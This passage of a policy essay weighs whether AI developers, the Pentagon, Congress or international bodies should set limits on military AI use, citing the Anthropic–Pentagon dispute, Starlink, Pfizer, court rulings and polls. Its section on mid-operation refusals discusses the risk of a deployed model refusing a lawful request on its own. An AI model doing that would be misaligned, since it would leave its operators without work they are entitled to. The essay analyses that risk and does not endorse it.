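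The argument for relying on voters to control the government's use of AI is weaker for domestic surveillance than for weapons. Elections restrain a government only if its opponents can organise, and a government that could identify the political loyalties of every citizen would be well placed to stop them from doing so.

Accountability is also a reason to involve Congress. Hegseth adopted the "any lawful use" policy in a memorandum, without a congressional vote. The contracts that followed are mostly secret, and voters can't hold officials to account for terms they can't read. Rosen points out that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards quickly, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight.

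Anthropic negotiated in private too, although it made its two limits public. The objection that company limits are undemocratic therefore applies about as well to secret government contracts. Publishing the usage terms would partly address this objection with little risk to security, because an enemy would learn almost nothing from a clause that forbids the Pentagon to track Americans with purchased phone data.

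People in other countries have no vote in any of this. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners.

### Fear of a refusal mid-operation

Michael says his main worry began after the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude. He wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). He took the question to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier. Anthropic says it had only routine technical discussions with its partners.

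Suppliers have refused wartime requests before. In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite service to Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. Elon Musk refused, and Ukraine's commanders had to plan around a foreign businessman's judgment. Musk later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

SpaceX could do this because it ran the network. Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, so the more immediate risks were that the model would refuse a request on its own or that the company would withhold a later version. Michael's own remedy was to have several suppliers, which deals with both risks fairly well. If one model refuses to analyse a photograph, an officer can give the photograph to another model.

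The government also has less need to remove every company's limits when it has several suppliers. Having several would not help if all the leading developers insisted on the same limits, because together they could block a lawful policy. But eight companies had agreed to the Pentagon's lawful-use terms by May, so the industry was not united against them.

### China and the existing rules

Another argument against such limits is that America's rivals will not accept them. If Chinese drones can choose targets in a second while American crews need twenty, the Americans may lose. This argument persuades many people. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll from that year in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it, but opinion changed when pollsters asked them to suppose that another country was building them.

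Heather Roff, the main author of the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, calls the argument a red herring in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*. She thinks accepting it means being responsible only when that is easy. But speed is an advantage, and she does not show that an army could do without it. A better reply is that speed helps only if the weapon hits the right targets. A swarm that an enemy can fool with painted trucks wastes ammunition and may hit the side that launched it. The argument also does not justify surveillance of Americans, because that would not help shoot down Chinese drones.

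Michael adds that the Pentagon already has plenty of rules and safety tests. Roff supports him, pointing out that targeting staff and lawyers review an operation before an attack. She also finds Anthropic's limit unclear, because "fully autonomous" could mean a weapon that decides by itself to go to war, which no sensible military wants, or one that finds its own target after launch, which several militaries already have.

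However, the Pentagon can rewrite many of its rules, and Hegseth's January memorandum suggests it might loosen them. As Rosen points out, the memorandum directs the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than using AI that does not behave quite as intended. Lawyers also can't forbid something that is legal. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance apparently did exclude something Michael wanted. He told Pirate Wires that mass surveillance was "not our business", which would mean the limit ruled out almost nothing the Pentagon wanted to do, but he also complained that the company would not let the Pentagon "bulk-collect public information on people".

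### What the maker knows

The main argument for letting developers set the limits is that they best understand how their products fail. In January, Amodei told Michael by email that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of "how these particular models behave", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He said the company was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise.

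This knowledge has gaps, because Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude to do and may know less than the Pentagon about how the model performs on classified work. Anthropic also earns money by persuading customers that its models are capable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reports that some experts blame years of industry marketing for the government's use of AI in high-stakes tasks. A warning that goes against the company's commercial interest deserves more trust than an advertisement, but refusing the Pentagon also won Anthropic many new users.

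Technical knowledge supports the limit on weapons much better than the limit on surveillance. An engineer may know that a model confuses drilling trucks with missile launchers, but she has no special authority on how much privacy citizens should give up for security. Amodei argues that the law has not caught up and that for now "we are the ones who see this technology on the front line". This is a good reason for Congress to listen to him, but a weaker reason to let him set the limits.

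Michael also thought it hypocritical of an AI company to collect data from the whole internet and then object when the Pentagon analyses data it has bought. The complaint may be fair, but Anthropic, unlike the government, has no power to arrest people.

### Aircraft, medicines and executions

Developers' defenders often say that makers of dangerous products limit how customers use them. An aircraft manual gives a maximum speed and weight, and a medicine's label gives a maximum dose. But the maker does not set these limits alone, because a regulator examines the evidence for them. Courts can also hold the maker liable if a defect kills someone.

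An aircraft maker that wrote "not reliable enough for night flights" in its manual would have to show its tests. Anthropic's limits have no such backing. No regulator has tested whether Claude is too unreliable for a particular weapon, and Amodei has given no figure that a regulator could check.

Makers of ordinary products also have less control than the comparison suggests. American doctors may prescribe a drug for a purpose the regulator never approved, and the manufacturer can't stop them. In military work, the law mostly expects suppliers to give warnings. When a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash at sea in 1983, his family blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the water pressure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications,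 the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The ruling suggests a sensible division of work on reliability, in which the developer reports defects and the government decides whether to accept them, but this doesn't protect the people the weapon might hit.

Execution drugs are a closer comparison for a moral refusal. In 2016 Pfizer restricted the sale of seven of its medicines so that prisons could not use them for lethal injections. Elected legislatures had made executions lawful, and the drugs would have worked. Pfizer limited how the medicines could be used after the sale by making its distributors promise not to resell them for executions. Some states looked for other suppliers or methods, such as the nitrogen gas Alabama used in a 2024 execution, but they did not forbid their hospitals to buy Pfizer's antibiotics.

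### Refusing to sell, keeping control and punishing refusal

Almost everyone, including Thayer, accepts that a company may refuse to sell, and the California judge who ruled for Anthropic said that the Pentagon may likewise choose its supplier. The exception to the company's freedom to refuse is an emergency in which only that company can supply something the country needs. Even then, making a company deliver a finished product is less intrusive than making its engineers train a new model for work they think is wrong.

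Control after the sale is more contentious, partly because people use "control" to mean two things. It can mean that a customer promises in a contract not to use a product in certain ways, or that the supplier keeps the power to approve operations or switch the product off. Pfizer's distributors agreed to the first kind of control, and Musk had the second kind over Starlink. Anthropic's two limits were only contractual promises, although Michael's account of the phone calls makes them sound like the second kind.

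A promise is fair if the customer can go elsewhere, but at the start of 2026 the Pentagon could not easily switch. Claude had until recently been the only frontier model authorised for classified work, and replacing it took months. A contract could reduce this problem by fixing the limits at signing, ruling out any need for the supplier's approval during operations, and requiring the supplier to keep the product running through a long handover. Anthropic offered a handover, but a commander would rather have one guaranteed by contract than rely on the company's goodwill.

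Punishing a refusal is the hardest of these to defend. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told reporters that "the solution to that problem is to cancel the contract". He joined a brief in which the Foundation for American Innovation supported Anthropic but asked the court to preserve the Pentagon's lawful powers. The Foundation argued that Congress did not mean supply chain designations to be a first resort. In October, 17 former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, warned that the appeals court's ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

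The government answers that it was removing a risk, and the appeals court agreed that the law does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Henderson replied in her dissent that the next supplier would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. That could make the military less safe. For example, a contractor might find that its model misidentifies ambulances in fog and want to forbid its use in bad weather. If the last company that insisted on a limit lost customers with no connection to the military, the contractor may say nothing.

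### What the public thinks

Polls from early 2026 suggest that more Americans would let companies set limits than would force them to give the military full access. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for a technology policy think tank, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. The results also depend on the wording. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked a more general question than Morning Consult's two weeks later. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), asked about human approval, and YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) tested a statement that favours arming soldiers.

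| Poll | Sample | Question, paraphrased | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February | 1,976 adults | Should AI companies be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or have to give the military full access? | 53% allow restrictions, 29% require full access |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if an AI company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes? | 42% company decides, 23% compromise, 17% military may use it |
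| ARI, March | 2,200 people | Should a human operator have to approve lethal force before an AI-powered military system can take a life? | 72% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov, 20–22 April | 1,120 adult citizens | Do you agree that the country should build Marines better rifles, and better software, when they ask? | 62% agree, 14% disagree |

Morning Consult mentioned two unpopular uses in its question, so some respondents may have been opposing surveillance more than supporting companies. Change Research mentioned no use and found less support for the company. YouGov's statement also included the view that the country should keep debating military action abroad while standing by its troops, so it is unclear which part people agreed with. Someone could also want both better software for Marines and a person to approve each strike.

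Party loyalty strongly affects which side people take. When Change Research described the dispute and named Hegseth, 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 62% of Republicans sided with him. The parties agree much more about the weapons themselves. In Morning Consult's survey, 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. That requirement is stricter than Anthropic's limit, which appears to allow a weapon to fire while a person watches and can stop it.

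People may support company limits without trusting the companies. In YouGov's survey *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 58% of 2,177 adult citizens trusted the military at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, compared with 47% for technology companies and 37% for the US government. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, an independent scientific or ethics board came first, but with only 22%. The military and AI companies got 14% each, and a quarter of people were not sure.

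### Who else could set the limits?

Legislation would address the complaint about accountability most directly. If Congress required a warrant to search purchased location data about Americans, the rule would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, and no developer could win a contract by offering looser terms. The Senate's draft defence bill is a modest attempt at this. But Congress is slow and new models arrive every few months, so a law would work better if it set the principle and left technical standards to a regulator. A later Congress could also repeal the law.

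Independent testing before deployment could settle much of the argument about reliability. Both sides could agree on a pass mark, and a tester that worked for neither could then run every supplier's model on the same pictures of launchers, drilling trucks and school buses. Amodei and Hegseth would have to accept the result even if it went against them. Most Americans favour independent expert testing of AI, according to Gallup. But a test covers only the situations its designers think of, and it can't settle whether the government should monitor its citizens.

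Legislative committees and inspectors could review how the AI was used. They can have the security clearances that a company's staff often lack, and they could read the logs that show how long an officer looked at each target. OpenAI says in its principles that it should not deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use. But inspectors need protection from the people they inspect. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

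An international agreement would address the argument about rivals, because a limit puts an army at less of a disadvantage if its enemies accept it too. As a small precedent, the United States, China, Britain and France have all said they will keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such promises are hard to check, because a drone looks the same whether or not its software waits for human approval.

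Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and that elected governments must shape AI's future. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
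- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from people who would misuse it.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami.

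His main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction, and the announcement doesn't mention weapons or define control. Being able to "step in" sounds like having a human on the loop. If the compact covered armies at all, that requirement would rule out a drone swarm that nobody can stop. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so it has the right members but will find it hard to agree on anything strict. If Washington did sign, it might accept a limit from other governments that it refused from a supplier. That would be consistent with Thayer's argument, because elected officials would have chosen the limit.
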